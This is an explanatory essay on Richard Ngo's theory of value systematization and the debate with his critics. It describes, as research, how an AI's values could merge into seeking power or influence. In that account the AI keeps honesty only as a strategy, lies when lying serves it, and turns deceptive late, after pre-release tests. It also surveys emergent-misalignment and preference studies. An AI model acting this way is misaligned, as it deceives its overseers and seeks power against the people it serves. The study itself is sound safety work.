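# Richard Ngo on value systematization, utilitarianism and moral realism

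## What Ngo means by value systematization

Value systematization is the process by which an agent comes to treat its separate values as instances of a few simpler and broader ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo described it in an October 2023 post, *Value systematization*. He thinks it is the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire far-reaching goals that conflict with what its makers intend, but he explains it first in people, because their values are easier to reason about.

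Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, then worked as an engineer on a safety team at DeepMind. In 2021, he dropped a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning to research AI governance at OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with him. He now works independently. He writes about the philosophy of science, ethics, politics and AI safety on his blog, Thinking Complete.

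Ngo wrote the 2023 post to give the word "coherence" a meaning that fits deep learning. Many arguments about AI risk assume that a capable agent will be coherent, meaning that it will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility. An agent maximizes expected utility by scoring every outcome and picking the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. Deep learning makes an AI by adjusting the numerical weights of a neural network until the network does well on its training tasks. Nobody writes a table of scores into the network, and it is hard to say what inside it would count as one. Ngo therefore describes a process by which the values of such a system might become more coherent. He concedes that the idea is very speculative, but argues that the existing notion of "coherence" was even more so.

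Ngo defines value systematization roughly as the process of an agent learning to represent its existing values as examples, or special cases, of other values that are simpler and wider in scope. Under this definition, an agent that merely picks up a new and unrelated value has not systematized its values.

### Belief systematization

Ngo models the idea on a more familiar one, which he calls belief systematization. He defines it the same way, with "beliefs" in place of "values", and his clearest examples come from the history of science. Geometers came to see Euclid's geometry as one case of a wider geometry that doesn't assume his fifth postulate, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as traits that raise genetic fitness.

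Another of his examples, Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, shows how such a change works. In Newton's mechanics a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, *mv*. In relativity it is *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light. For an airliner at 250 metres per second the two answers differ by less than one part in a trillion. At half the speed of light they differ by about 15 per cent, and Newton's is wrong. A physicist who learns relativity therefore keeps the old formula as an approximation for the special case in which *v* is small. (Newton's law of gravity similarly follows from general relativity as an approximation for weak fields and slow bodies.) But the physicist has to abandon Newton's assumption that time is the same for all observers.

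Belief systematization also happens in ordinary life, as when a person's odd behaviour makes sense once we learn of a hidden motive. Forming the concept of a cat after seeing a dozen cats also counts, but Ngo calls that "low-level" systematization and is more interested in the explicit, high-level kind. In 2023 he knew of no high-level case in an AI. The closest example he knew of was grokking, in which a neural network that seems to have stopped improving on its training data suddenly gets much better at new examples if training continues. The usual explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which generalize. Ngo writes that if he had to sum up value systematization in a phrase, it would be "grokking values".

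### Values, goals and strategies

To extend the idea from beliefs to values, Ngo defines values as concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, or terminally, such as happiness, freedom, respect and love. Goals are outcomes that instantiate values, such as a good career or a close community. Strategies are ways of reaching goals. They matter only instrumentally, and an agent will usually drop a strategy that has stopped working.

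Ngo admits that motivations do not really divide into terminal and instrumental, and he uses "goals" for the fuzzy region in between. A commenter on the post raised honesty and courage as a harder case. Honesty cannot be just a strategy if people care about it for itself, but it does not look like an outcome either. A deontologist, someone who holds that rules forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, will not tell one lie now for a 10 per cent chance of preventing twenty later, although on average that trade would mean fewer lies. Ngo replied that honesty is a value insofar as people care about it intrinsically, and can also be a strategy insofar as they find it useful, and he offered to loosen his wording. This allows the same commitment to shift from a value to a strategy, which matters for what follows.

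Because values are concepts, they depend on an agent's other concepts. Philosophers and AI researchers call the full set of concepts an agent uses to understand the world its ontology. When the ontology changes, a value can end up referring to nothing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent with a goal about temperature. The agent learns that temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its goal is now about atoms. Then it adopts a quantum picture of the world in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, and it is no longer clear what would satisfy the goal.

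People go through milder versions of this. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo lists losing one's belief in God and changing one's mind about free will among the large shifts. He also imagines two deontologists with almost the same values, both opposed to coercion, who come to think of a mind as made up of parts, or subagents, with interests of their own. This raises the question of whether it counts as coercion when the "moral" part of a mind bullies the rest with guilt. One of them decides that only coercion of other people matters, while the other starts to object to the internal kind too and eases off on self-reproach.

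### Simplicity against conservatism

When scientists systematize beliefs, they trade off simplicity against fit with the data. Values have no data to fit, so in Ngo's account the tradeoff is between simplicity and preserving the agent's existing values and goals. He calls the preference for preserving them conservatism, in a non-political sense. Simplicity and conservatism are both "meta-values", or standards for which values to have.

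Neither simplicity nor conservatism makes sense alone. As one of Ngo's critics remarked in the comments, the simplest values are no values. Ngo illustrates the problem with pure conservatism in *Coalitional agency*, a 2024 follow-up, using a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven. The believer grows wiser and concludes that there are no souls and no heaven. They could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. If they insisted on keeping it exactly as it was, they would have to act on ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which God did exist, which would mean rebuilding much of the ontology they had just abandoned. How simple a value is thus depends on the concepts an agent already uses, so "doing what God wants" is a simple value for a believer but a very awkward one for an atheist.

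Ngo does not say how to measure the pull toward systematizing values or the pull toward conserving them, or how an agent should trade one off against the other. When asked about this in the comments, he said that people should neither fully systematize their values nor fully conserve them, and that finding the right balance, if there is one, would require a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

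*Coalitional agency* offers an informal model instead of a formula. Ngo treats each of an agent's goals as a subagent with its own interests, which bargains with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. The goals the agent ends up with then depend heavily on the ones it started with, because an early goal can lock in influence before cleverer ones appear. He calls this speculative and vague too. He also revised what he meant by conservatism, after the researcher Scott Garrabrant convinced him that he had been conflating two ideas. He now says he mainly means an obligation to the interests of agents that already exist. This is a stronger notion than in the 2023 post, where conservatism was simply a criterion that an agent's new values might meet well or badly.

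### How an honest person comes to lie

Ngo's clearest case of value systematization is the move to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that brings about the most welfare overall. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about welfare. Ngo only briefly sketches how this can change the way someone values honesty, so the details in the following example are not his. A woman tells the truth because she thinks truthfulness is good in itself, and she also values kindness and fairness. When honesty and kindness conflict, as when a friend asks her opinion of a bad novel, she has no method for choosing between them and goes by feel.

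In time she notices that telling the truth, being kind and sharing fairly all tend to leave people better off. She can now replace these three concepts with one, people's welfare, which is clearly simpler. She can also use it to decide what to do about the novel, where the three gave no answer, by choosing whatever will leave people better off.

She still approves of honesty, but now because it usually does good. It used to be one of her values and has become a strategy, and people give up strategies that stop being useful. When a lie would do more good than the truth, she tells it, which her younger self would have refused to do.

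She still tells the truth nearly all the time, because utilitarians rarely work out the consequences of each act from scratch. As Ngo notes in answer to a different question, they can "cache" their instrumental goals and follow them by default. The change in her values may therefore be complete for years before it affects her behavior.

The parallel with physics is weakest when she considers the lie. A measurement can decide between Newton and Einstein where they disagree, but when welfare and honesty conflict, she can only consult her old values, one of which condemns the lie. Ngo concedes that utilitarians have to accept many conclusions that other people find repugnant, and says that the view therefore attracts mainly those who care about simplicity far more than conservatism. One commenter wanted him to call this case "attempted" systematization, and thought utilitarianism was less like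 relativity than like the theory that the universe is an infinite jumble of random stuff, which is very simple but gives absurd predictions.

### Gentler cases

In Ngo's other human examples, the resulting values stay closer to the original ones. People extend their concern for themselves and those around them to a far wider moral circle. Someone who minds many different harms to nature becomes an environmentalist. A child who wants to win games grows into an adult who wants large achievements. These descriptions are recognizable, but nobody has measured systematization in these cases, and each has rival explanations. For example, the ambitious adult may still want the same thing as the child, which is to win, but in bigger contests. A commenter raised a similar objection to the moral circle example. Ngo had suggested that morality itself rests on systematizing, from concern for one's own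 welfare to concern for that of others. The commenter thought that children learn concern for others through direct teaching and social reward and punishment, and that systematizing comes in later, if at all, when people look beyond their family or tribe.

One of the examples has related survey evidence. Moral foundations theory, in psychology, traces moral judgement to five sources, one of which is care for others and the avoidance of harm. Ngo thinks that many Westerners have systematized their morality around harm and treat the other four as means of avoiding it, so they seldom condemn a disgusting act that hurts nobody. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt presented stories of such acts to twelve groups and reported the results in *The Righteous Mind*. In one story, a man has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a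 majority, 73 per cent, would tolerate this. Working-class adults a few blocks away were often baffled when Haidt asked them *why* it was wrong. The difference fits Ngo's description, but it also suggests that explicit systematizing may be more a habit of educated Westerners than a general feature of minds, as another commenter argued.

Ngo warns against relying too heavily on moral examples, because people feel the urge to systematize most strongly in morality and only weakly elsewhere. Hardly anyone, for example, tries to derive their taste in food from a few principles. He thinks AIs may systematize much less than humans do.

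In a later note, Ngo wondered whether some systematization also happens unconsciously. Small children fear many things without knowing why. Then they learn about death, and many of those fears seem to center on it. Fear of death would then be a systematized value, like utilitarianism, but a visceral one whose influence people seldom notice. Ngo tentatively pictures the mind as two overlapping upside-down pyramids, one resting on a few gut motivations and the other on a few philosophical ones. In the second, the mind tries to systematize whatever it can observe of the first. He says he feels "pretty confused about this".

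### Value concretization

In the opposite process, which Ngo calls value concretization, an agent's values become more specific and narrower in scope. For example, someone who sets out to do good in general may end up caring mostly about one cause, or someone who cared about friendship may come to care about their particular friends. His fuller example is an AI that has learned to value acquiring resources, and whose developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. In those settings, valuing money leads to the same reward as valuing resources. If the concept of money is simpler to represent than that of resources, the AI may gradually lose the broader value during this training.

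The same tendency towards simplicity can therefore broaden a value or narrow it, depending on which version is simpler for the agent. This makes the account harder to test, because either result will seem to support it unless someone can say beforehand which version is simpler.

Ngo regards the two movements as complementary, and one can trigger the other. Suppose an agent has *N* values, and *N* − 1 of them merge into a single broad one. The remaining value now makes up a disproportionate share of the total complexity. If there were five equally complex values, and the merged value is no more complex than any one of them, that share rises from a fifth to at least half. Dropping the remaining value is now the easiest way to greatly simplify the whole set, so concretization may remove it, even though the value hasn't changed and the agent may have found no fault with it.

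## How systematized values could make an AI misaligned

An assistant like ChatGPT often has to decide which instructions to follow and how. In *Value systematization*, Ngo suggests modelling these decisions as a balance between values such as obedience, brevity and kindness. He grants that it was controversial to describe the chatbots of 2023 as having "values", but he expects the term to apply straightforwardly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can carry out tasks in a wide range of domains. His account of how an AGI could go wrong starts with one that mostly behaves well.

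### From training to misalignment

Developers train an AI partly by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that behaviour that earns a high score, or reward, becomes more likely. Ngo expects an AGI's first values to be close to whatever strategies earn reward. Users will generally approve of some of these values, such as obedience, reliability and honesty. They will approve of others only in certain contexts, such as curiosity, getting access to more tools, forming emotional connections with people and coordinating with other AIs. People disapprove of a third group of values but often reward them by mistake. Ngo's examples are stockpiling resources and appearing trustworthy even when the AI doesn't deserve trust. An AI may come to value appearing trustworthy because a rater who cannot check an answer may score a confident wrong one as highly as a right one.

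An AI with this mixture of values would behave acceptably on the whole. Ngo thinks a "treacherous turn", cooperating while weak and attacking once strong, is unlikely at this stage because it would conflict with so many of the AI's values. The AI would rarely act on its bad values, and mostly when doing so conflicted little with its good ones.

Problems arise if the AI then systematizes its values. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as cases of gaining power over the world. Another that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might merge these into gaining influence over humans. The new values are much more far-reaching than the old ones, because an AI can always gain more power, whereas a good library might satisfy its curiosity.

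The AI can stay honest for a long time after this change, because telling the truth is usually a good way to gain influence. But its honesty is now a strategy, and it will lie when a lie works better. The woman who became a utilitarian will do the same, but for the sake of other people's welfare.

Systematization can also turn out well. In one of Ngo's benign examples, an AI that values human morality and coordinating with other AIs comes to value benevolence towards other agents in general. He gives no rule for predicting whether a given set of values will systematize well or badly. Much of his worry is that the process seems hard to predict or detect, and that an AI may meet new situations in which it could seize power.

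### Simplicity and conservatism in a neural network

Ngo called this picture "very vague and high-level" and looked for features of deep learning that might produce the two tendencies he describes. Conservatism could come from gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that reduces its error. Because each step is small, the network's representations of values should change slowly. The error signal can also fade as it travels back from the output through the layers, so values encoded in early layers may be especially hard to dislodge. Developers might deliberately strengthen this conservatism, for instance by making the steps smaller, since a model whose core motivations keep shifting is unreliable.

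The total change in the weights would be a poor measure of how much the values have changed. A small change in the weights could leave nearly every goal in place but alter which goals are terminal and which are instrumental. Ngo would rather measure conservatism by the circuits, or working parts of the network, that cause a given output. He said research on formalizing explanations of networks was relevant, but he had no such measure yet.

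The pull towards simplicity is better established. Gradient descent already tends to find simple solutions, and developers usually strengthen the tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its basic form, a step replaces each weight *w* with

*w* − *η*(∂*L*/∂*w* + *λw*)

where *L* is the error on the training data, *η* is the size of the step and *λ* is the strength of the decay. Once the network fits its training data, the first term in the brackets is close to zero. The second keeps pushing the weights down.

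The same pressure would explain grokking, the late improvement on new examples to which Ngo likened value systematization. Researchers often study grokking with clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock makes 2. They train a small network on part of the addition table and test it on the rest. At first the network memorizes the training sums, so its error on them falls almost to zero, but it still fails on the others. Much later, with further training, it starts getting those right too. Memorizing many separate sums takes larger weights than using one method that works for all of them, so weight decay gradually pushes the network toward the method, even though both fit the training data equally well.

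By analogy, the AI's early values would be like the memorized sums and the systematized value like the general method. The analogy supports the claim that a network may move to something simpler after its behaviour has stopped improving. It is much less useful for predicting what that simpler thing will be. Unseen sums have right answers, so a network that learned the wrong method would fail a test on them. But an AI that seeks influence and one that is benevolent could show the same good behaviour in training and act differently only in situations that training left out.

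Ngo also mentions pressures that could work through an AI's reasoning. If developers reward an AI for accurately stating its intentions before it acts, it may start to favour intentions that are quick to state and justify, and further training could then build that preference into its weights. An AI might also choose simpler values itself and try to steer its training so that it keeps them.

Ngo leaves open whether simpler values would make the whole model simpler. "Do what produces the most welfare" is a short instruction, but following it requires far more knowledge about consequences than following "don't lie". Training acts on the entire network, so simplifying the part that represents values could add more complexity elsewhere. Ngo points out that an agent can store and reuse its usual strategies. This answers a worry about speed, but the stored strategies also take up space in the network.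 He guesses that the solution lies in "a more sophisticated notion of 'simplicity'". Without one, it is unclear whether the best-supported part of his mechanism pushes towards broad values at all.

### Deception, squiggles and reward

Ngo applies the account to three older ideas about how AI could go wrong. One is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well so that it can better pursue a different goal later. If Ngo is right, an AI could become deceptive gradually, although writers on the subject tend to treat a model as either deceptive or not. An AI that started with fairly good values would already know how to behave well. After its values shifted, it would only have to decide to keep behaving that way until it could act decisively, so very little inside it would need to change except its reason for behaving well.

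The shift might also come late. Ngo compares the AI to a politician who promises to govern well but only thinks seriously about what to do with power after winning the election. If new situations trigger systematization, a test before release might find no deceptive plan because the AI doesn't have one yet.

Value concretization might push the other way. If a hidden goal hardly ever affects what an AI does, and a deceptive AI earns the same reward as a sincere one, it may be simpler for the AI to care about human values directly. Continued training could then remove the unused goal. Ngo treats this as a possible constant force towards good behaviour, so that an AI could move back and forth. He had no evidence of it in networks and asked readers for relevant work.

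Ngo is more sceptical of the scenario, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles (paperclips in an older version) that mean nothing to humans. Such an AI would have taken systematization to an extreme. Ngo argues that its earlier self would find the squiggles as alien as we do and would hesitate to change its values so radically. He expects early AGIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data and therefore need to simplify more.

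He also doubts that squiggles are the simplest thing to value. Even a superintelligence would think with concepts at many scales, just as people use both "atom" and "economy". "Maximizing power" could be about as simple for it as a molecular pattern, and much closer to the values it started with. "Maximizing human flourishing" might not be far behind. In later writing, Ngo argued for the squiggle scenario, then returned to conservatism as an objection. He suggested that an AI might even give up some intelligence to keep its goals, though he called this an intuition. The argument does little to rule out an AI that wants power.

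In the last scenario, the AI wants reward itself. Completing tasks and hiding mistakes both tend to raise an AI's score, so an AI that understands it is in training might systematize them into the goal of getting a high score. Ngo accepts that this is a very simple value during training. But when training stops, there is no score, and the AI can no longer use the value to decide what to do. He compares applying the value then to asking what evolution would have wanted for the future of humanity. He expects further systematization to favour values that still apply when nobody is scoring the AI.

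The alignment researcher Paul Christiano counters that an AI could learn to care about reward on the condition that its current episode, or attempt at a task, ends up in the training data. This value would still guide the AI after release, because it could always act as if the episode would be used in training. Ngo replies that "ending up in the training data" is a messy concept. Whether an episode ends up there may depend on what the AI does in it, or developers may be training several versions of the model in different ways. An AI with strong evidence that it is not in training would also have to work out what would score well in a bizarre and improbable world. Ngo therefore thinks the AI would drift towards caring about real-world outcomes.

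That reply assumes that an AI will tend to revise a messy goal, which is the point in dispute. An AI could keep following a rough rule about reward, as people do with most of their rules. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a project that describes a possible future of AI, lists several hypotheses about the goals its imagined model, Agent-3, would have. One is reward, and another is goals that correlated with reward in training, including power and resources. Under Ngo's account, an AI could start with the first kind of goal and end up with the second.

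### Power as a means or an end

A commenter on Ngo's post found this less plausible than the standard story, in which AIs seek power only because it helps them get other things. Philosophers call power a convergent instrumental goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains this to mean that instrumentally rational agents tend by default to seek power under most possible final goals. The commenter pointed to effective altruists and Black Lives Matter activists, who wanted power in order to help people or change institutions, and asked why an AI would come to want it for its own sake.

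Ngo answered that, in the standard story, he finds it more compelling that the AI's final goals relate to what training rewarded than that they are random. Gathering resources and gaining access to tools are useful for many tasks, so training will often reward them, and the AI may come to want them for their own sake. He calls these "convergent final goals". Curiosity and the wish for success seem to work partly like this in people. Ngo adds that an AGI might also systematize other goals, but he finds those harder to reason about.

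The difference affects what an AI does once power stops being useful. An AI that wants power only to cure a disease has no further need of it once the disease is gone, but one that wants power for its own sake will keep seeking it. Ngo's answer makes it plausible that an AI could come to value tools or resources for their own sake. Turning several such desires into one general desire for power still depends on systematization.

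### Experiments on AI models

In October 2023, Ngo remarked that there were no examples yet of high-level belief systematization in AIs. A commenter disagreed at the time, noting that early GPT models could add some two-digit numbers and GPT-3 could add all of them. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 from scratch, so it had no earlier beliefs about addition to reinterpret. Ngo's remark is now out of date as a description of what AI can do. By late 2026, models were doing original research in mathematics, where it is common to find general results that cover known cases. But new proofs don't show whether a model reorganizes its own beliefs in this way during training.

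For values, the largest relevant experiment tested whether models' preferences fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers repeated the questions, with the options in both orders, and treated the value of each outcome *x* to a model as a bell curve with mean *μ*ₓ and variance *σ*ₓ². The predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

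*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should pick *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better these curves predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Larger models were more coherent. The largest had cyclic preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time. This fits Ngo's expectation that AI values will become more coherent. But coherence is a weaker property than systematization, since someone can rank 500 dishes consistently without having any general principle of taste. The study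 also compared different models, so it could not show any one model's values merging.

One of its tests comes closer to Ngo's distinction between ends and means. Mazeika's team wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led with different probabilities to two final ones. The larger the model, the more it seemed to value the starting situations for what they led to, and this effect vanished when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities. So models seem to value some things as means, but Ngo's account also requires that they previously valued those things as ends.

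The results on power fit Ngo's prediction less well. The researchers scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the scores with the models' preferences. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, but larger models did not favour it more. Most, but not all, larger models were strongly averse to coercive power. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their own strongest preferences had flipped, which looks like conservatism. The predicted move towards power was absent, but Ngo was describing future AGIs, so an aversion to coercion in 2025 doesn't refute him.

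All this rests mainly on models' stated preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently in different deployment settings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' actual choices were only moderately coherent, and another by Huang and colleagues in which different models professed nearly identical values but often acted otherwise. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) discusses work by Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences predicted which donations models recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A stable ranking on a questionnaire may therefore be weak evidence of what drives a model elsewhere.

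We also can't tell how many underlying values a model has by counting the ones it expresses in conversation. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values in real conversations with an AI and sorted them into five top-level groups. The researchers built that hierarchy with the help of a language model, so it may not match anything in the AI they studied. An AI with a single overriding value could also express thousands of others as ways of serving it.

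*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports denser "value crystallization", roughly the settling of many human viewpoints into one consistent outlook, in larger models. The cause it proposes closely resembles Ngo's pull towards simplicity. It starts from an estimate that a model can store about 3.64 bits per parameter, or adjustable number. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the text it learns from, so it must discard particulars and keep general patterns, including patterns of judgement. But a larger model has more room, so if limited space were the whole explanation, a smaller model trained on the same data should have to compress more. Ngo himself expects large networks to need less simplicity than brains do because they have more room.

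*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, reports that narrow training can have broad effects. They fine-tuned language models, or trained finished models a little further, on answers containing code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, as Giordani recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a coding model from the Chinese Qwen family. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for teaching purposes.

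Giordani's experiments suggest that the models had lost some earlier training, although they first appeared to have found a simple, general value behind the bad code, something like "do harm". He compared three versions of the Qwen model: the raw one, the one its developers had trained to be helpful and safe, and the one fine-tuned on insecure code. He measured how likely each was to produce a reply about wishing to kill dangerous humans. The safe version was very unlikely to produce it, while the other two were much more likely to, and by similar amounts. Giordani concludes that the fine-tuning weakened the safety training and let older behaviour return, though he doesn't regard his evidence as definitive.

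In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) located a pattern of internal activity that was tied to the persona a model adopts and was present before any fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding it to a model without the fine-tuning made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned. The bad code thus seems to have activated a broad disposition that the model already had, whereas in Ngo's account the broad value forms out of narrower ones. Nadaf also found that the same amount of bad data did more general damage when spread over four subjects. This result fits Ngo's account better, since one would expect it if a model generalizes from what its training examples have in common.

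In none of these experiments did researchers follow one model through training to see whether a broad value absorbs its narrower ones. To do that, they would need to start with a model that tells the truth even when a lie would serve its other aims, train it further, and check whether it began to lie in exactly the cases where some broader value favoured lying. They would also have to examine the model's internal activity, because a model that starts telling the truth for a new reason may behave exactly as before. Mazeika's team could partly read from a model's internal activity how much it valued an outcome, but not whether it valued that outcome for its own sake.

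## Why would a mind simplify its values? Ngo and the critics

Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and then notices that a simpler value, W, would account for all of them. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, asked in the comments on *Value systematization* why the agent would start to value W instead. It cares about X, Y and Z, and finding out what they have in common gives it no reason to stop. At most it would use W as a shortcut when planning in a hurry, and it would keep checking that it was still getting X, Y and Z.

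Ruthenis once held almost the same view as Ngo. On that older view, training first gives a mind a set of habits, each useful only in certain situations. Once the mind can reason, it needs a goal, and none of the habits is good enough to serve as one. Training therefore instils a drive to work out what purpose the habits serve together, and to pursue it. Ruthenis still finds this plausible but convoluted, because the drive would have to be strong enough to overrule coalitions of the mind's other values.

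Ruthenis also rejected explanations based on gradient descent, arguing that we expect systematization because we see it in people, mostly when they do moral philosophy, and people do not learn by gradient descent. This is a good reason to look for a different cause in people. But a network's values could still become simpler for a reason that does not apply to people, such as weight decay, without the network having to want the change.

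### Caring about the economy for Bob's sake

Ruthenis's own explanation starts from the fact that we model the world at several levels, such as people, social groups and countries. Each level has far fewer variables than the one below. An agent that plans at a high level needs to know how good each high-level state is, and it can work this out from the values it already has:

*u*′(*h*) = Σ *P*(*l* | *h*) *u*(*l*)

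Here *h* is a high-level state, *l* is a low-level state that might go with it, and *u* is the agent's original scoring of low-level states. The value of *h* is the average of *u* over the low-level states that might go with *h*, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent cares only about Alice and Bob, and scores a situation by the expected number of them with good jobs. With invented numbers, if Alice has a 90 per cent chance of a good job in a strong economy and Bob has an 80 per cent chance, a strong economy scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. A weak economy, where their chances are 60 and 50 per cent, scores 1.1. The agent will favour a strong economy, and an observer might think it cared about everyone's prosperity.

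Now suppose a reform would raise the chance of a strong economy from 50 to 80 per cent but wipe out Bob's trade. If the agent looks only at the economy, it will calculate that the reform raises its score from 1.4 to 1.58. But Bob would have no chance of a good job in either economy, and Alice's chance would be 84 per cent, so the real score would fall to 0.84. An agent that remembers why it wanted a strong economy will oppose the reform.

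Ruthenis thinks that an ideal agent would always remember that it valued large-scale things for the sake of something else, but that people forget. The more someone reasons about large groups, the more they come to value large-scale things for themselves, which is how a deontologist might become a utilitarian. Value concretization would be the same translation in the other direction, from large-scale values to smaller-scale ones, and Ruthenis thinks this leaves nothing more to explain.

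Ruthenis does allow one kind of simplification that an ideal agent would welcome: dropping a value that never affects its decisions. Imagine a psychopath who loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The psychopath would always lose more money and power by killing than the thrill is worth, and so never acts on the urge. The psychopath may as well get rid of it, because doing so saves thought and changes no decision. Moving from honesty to welfare does change decisions, because the new utilitarian will tell lies that were forbidden under the old values.

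### Whether the old values were clear enough to keep

Ngo agreed that thinking in levels is closely related to systematization, but he denied that the lower levels stay as they were. Before Darwin, people could see that organisms were somehow well fitted to their environments, but their idea of fitness was mixed up with theology. After Darwin, they realized the old concept had never quite made sense. Ngo thinks values change in the same way. Someone with two moral rules that conflict has no procedure for choosing between them, and may not know exactly what the rules cover, such as what counts as lying. They can keep the rules and put up with the gaps, or adopt a simpler value that fills the gaps but may change the rules a great deal. Ngo argued that a highly capable mind will probably have ways of noticing when its thinking doesn't make sense and correcting it.

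Ruthenis replied that deontologists do choose when their rules conflict, by working out which rule matters more to them. One could model them as having two scores, *u*₁ and *u*₂, and picking the action with the highest total. Ngo called this "straightforwardly incorrect", because deontologists reject that kind of maximizing. He pointed to the trolley problem, where many deontologists approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one, but disapprove of pushing a person onto the track to stop it. They also say that it makes no moral difference whether you act with a lever or with your hands. Their rules can be used to argue for different answers, so there may be no settled total to maximize.

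Ruthenis then suggested treating a rule as a prediction about behaviour. "Don't kill" assigns killing a very low probability, and a standard mathematical conversion turns such probabilities into scores. Ngo answered that this only moves the vagueness elsewhere. Suppose the probability could be either one in a thousand or one in a million. The two versions of the rule hardly differ in daily life, but when "don't kill" clashes with another rule, which version a person holds may decide the outcome. Since clashes are rare, a person's ordinary behaviour gives little evidence about which number is right.

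This is a good answer to the claim that conflicting rules already contain a solution, but it does not show that people need one. Another commenter asked why someone shouldn't simply follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do, and what it would mean for a set of values not to "make sense". Ngo did not reply in the thread. His argument depends on the answer, because a mind that is happy to go by feel has no reason to give up something it cares about for a clearer rule.

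Even such a mind might change its rules, though not necessarily by simplifying them. A different commenter suggested that a deontologist could add an exception each time two rules clash, so that one rule wins in situations of that kind. The commenter compared this to chess, where beginners learn fixed values for the pieces. Experts learn how a piece's worth depends on the others around it, and then learn the exceptions to those principles too. Under this model, experience would make a person's values clearer and more complicated. Somebody objected that chess players have one overriding aim, to win, and can judge an exception by whether it serves that aim. The commenter who had made the comparison thought that a feeling that one choice was better than another could guide moral learning in the same way.

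### The gear

Ruthenis separated changes in values from changes in beliefs by imagining an agent that has a perfect model of the world and loves Alice and Bob. Ruthenis argued that this agent might promote everyone's welfare for Alice and Bob's sake, but would never come to value it for its own sake. Ngo agreed entirely. He also accepted that forgetting explains part of what happens in people, but he thought the wish for better-defined values was probably the larger cause, since nobody has a perfect model.

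Ruthenis had said that understanding social groups doesn't change how we feel about our friends. Ngo disagreed, because students' political identities often affect their friendships, and Ruthenis conceded that people were a messy example. They then considered someone who wants one particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and later learns what the gear does in the whole mechanism. Why would learning this change what they want?

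Ngo gave several possible reasons. As the gear wears down, its owner may have to decide what counts as the same gear. Relativity makes "spinning" and "minute" depend on the observer. Or the owner may realize that they cared about whichever gear drives the piston, and had the wrong one in mind. Ruthenis answered that these were corrections to beliefs. If you are about to send money to a friend and find that you have a stranger's account number, you change the number, but your feelings about your friend stay the same.

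Ngo then imagined a gear that repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. It is hard to say where this gear ends and another begins, but "the gear that moves the piston" might still have a clear and simple definition. An owner could switch to valuing whichever gear moves the piston, without having made any mistake. Ruthenis called this learning about one's values, because people cannot inspect their values directly and must guess at them, and a new question can show that a guess was wrong.

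That distinction matters less in practice than in the argument. Neither people nor today's neural networks can directly observe their own values. If such an agent concludes that it "really" cared about the piston all along, it will behave like one whose values have changed. An AI could likewise conclude that it had always cared about power, and its users would have the same problem whether or not its values had changed.

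By the end, Ngo suspected he and Ruthenis were talking about different things. He reduced his position to two claims. The first is that agents will systematize their values to the extent that they value simplicity, which he thinks most agents strongly do. The second is that they will do so to the extent that their concepts are incomplete and they want clear preferences across many situations. Ruthenis accepted that this could happen but thought it less important than translation between levels, because a preference for simplicity has to be stronger than the values it overrides, and the further it shifts them, the stronger it has to be. People sometimes leave a difficult partner for someone easier to get along with, but Ruthenis thought most changes in values were not like that.

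A preference for simplicity can also be too strong, since the simplest values are no values at all. Ngo needs one strong enough to make an agent override honesty but not so strong that it stops valuing welfare. He has considered replacing simplicity with "well-foundedness", the ability to derive everything from a small set of premises. That would rule out having no values, since nothing follows from an empty set. But if the new value W let an agent derive its old values X, Y and Z unchanged, the agent would act as before, and the worrying cases are those in which its behavior changes.

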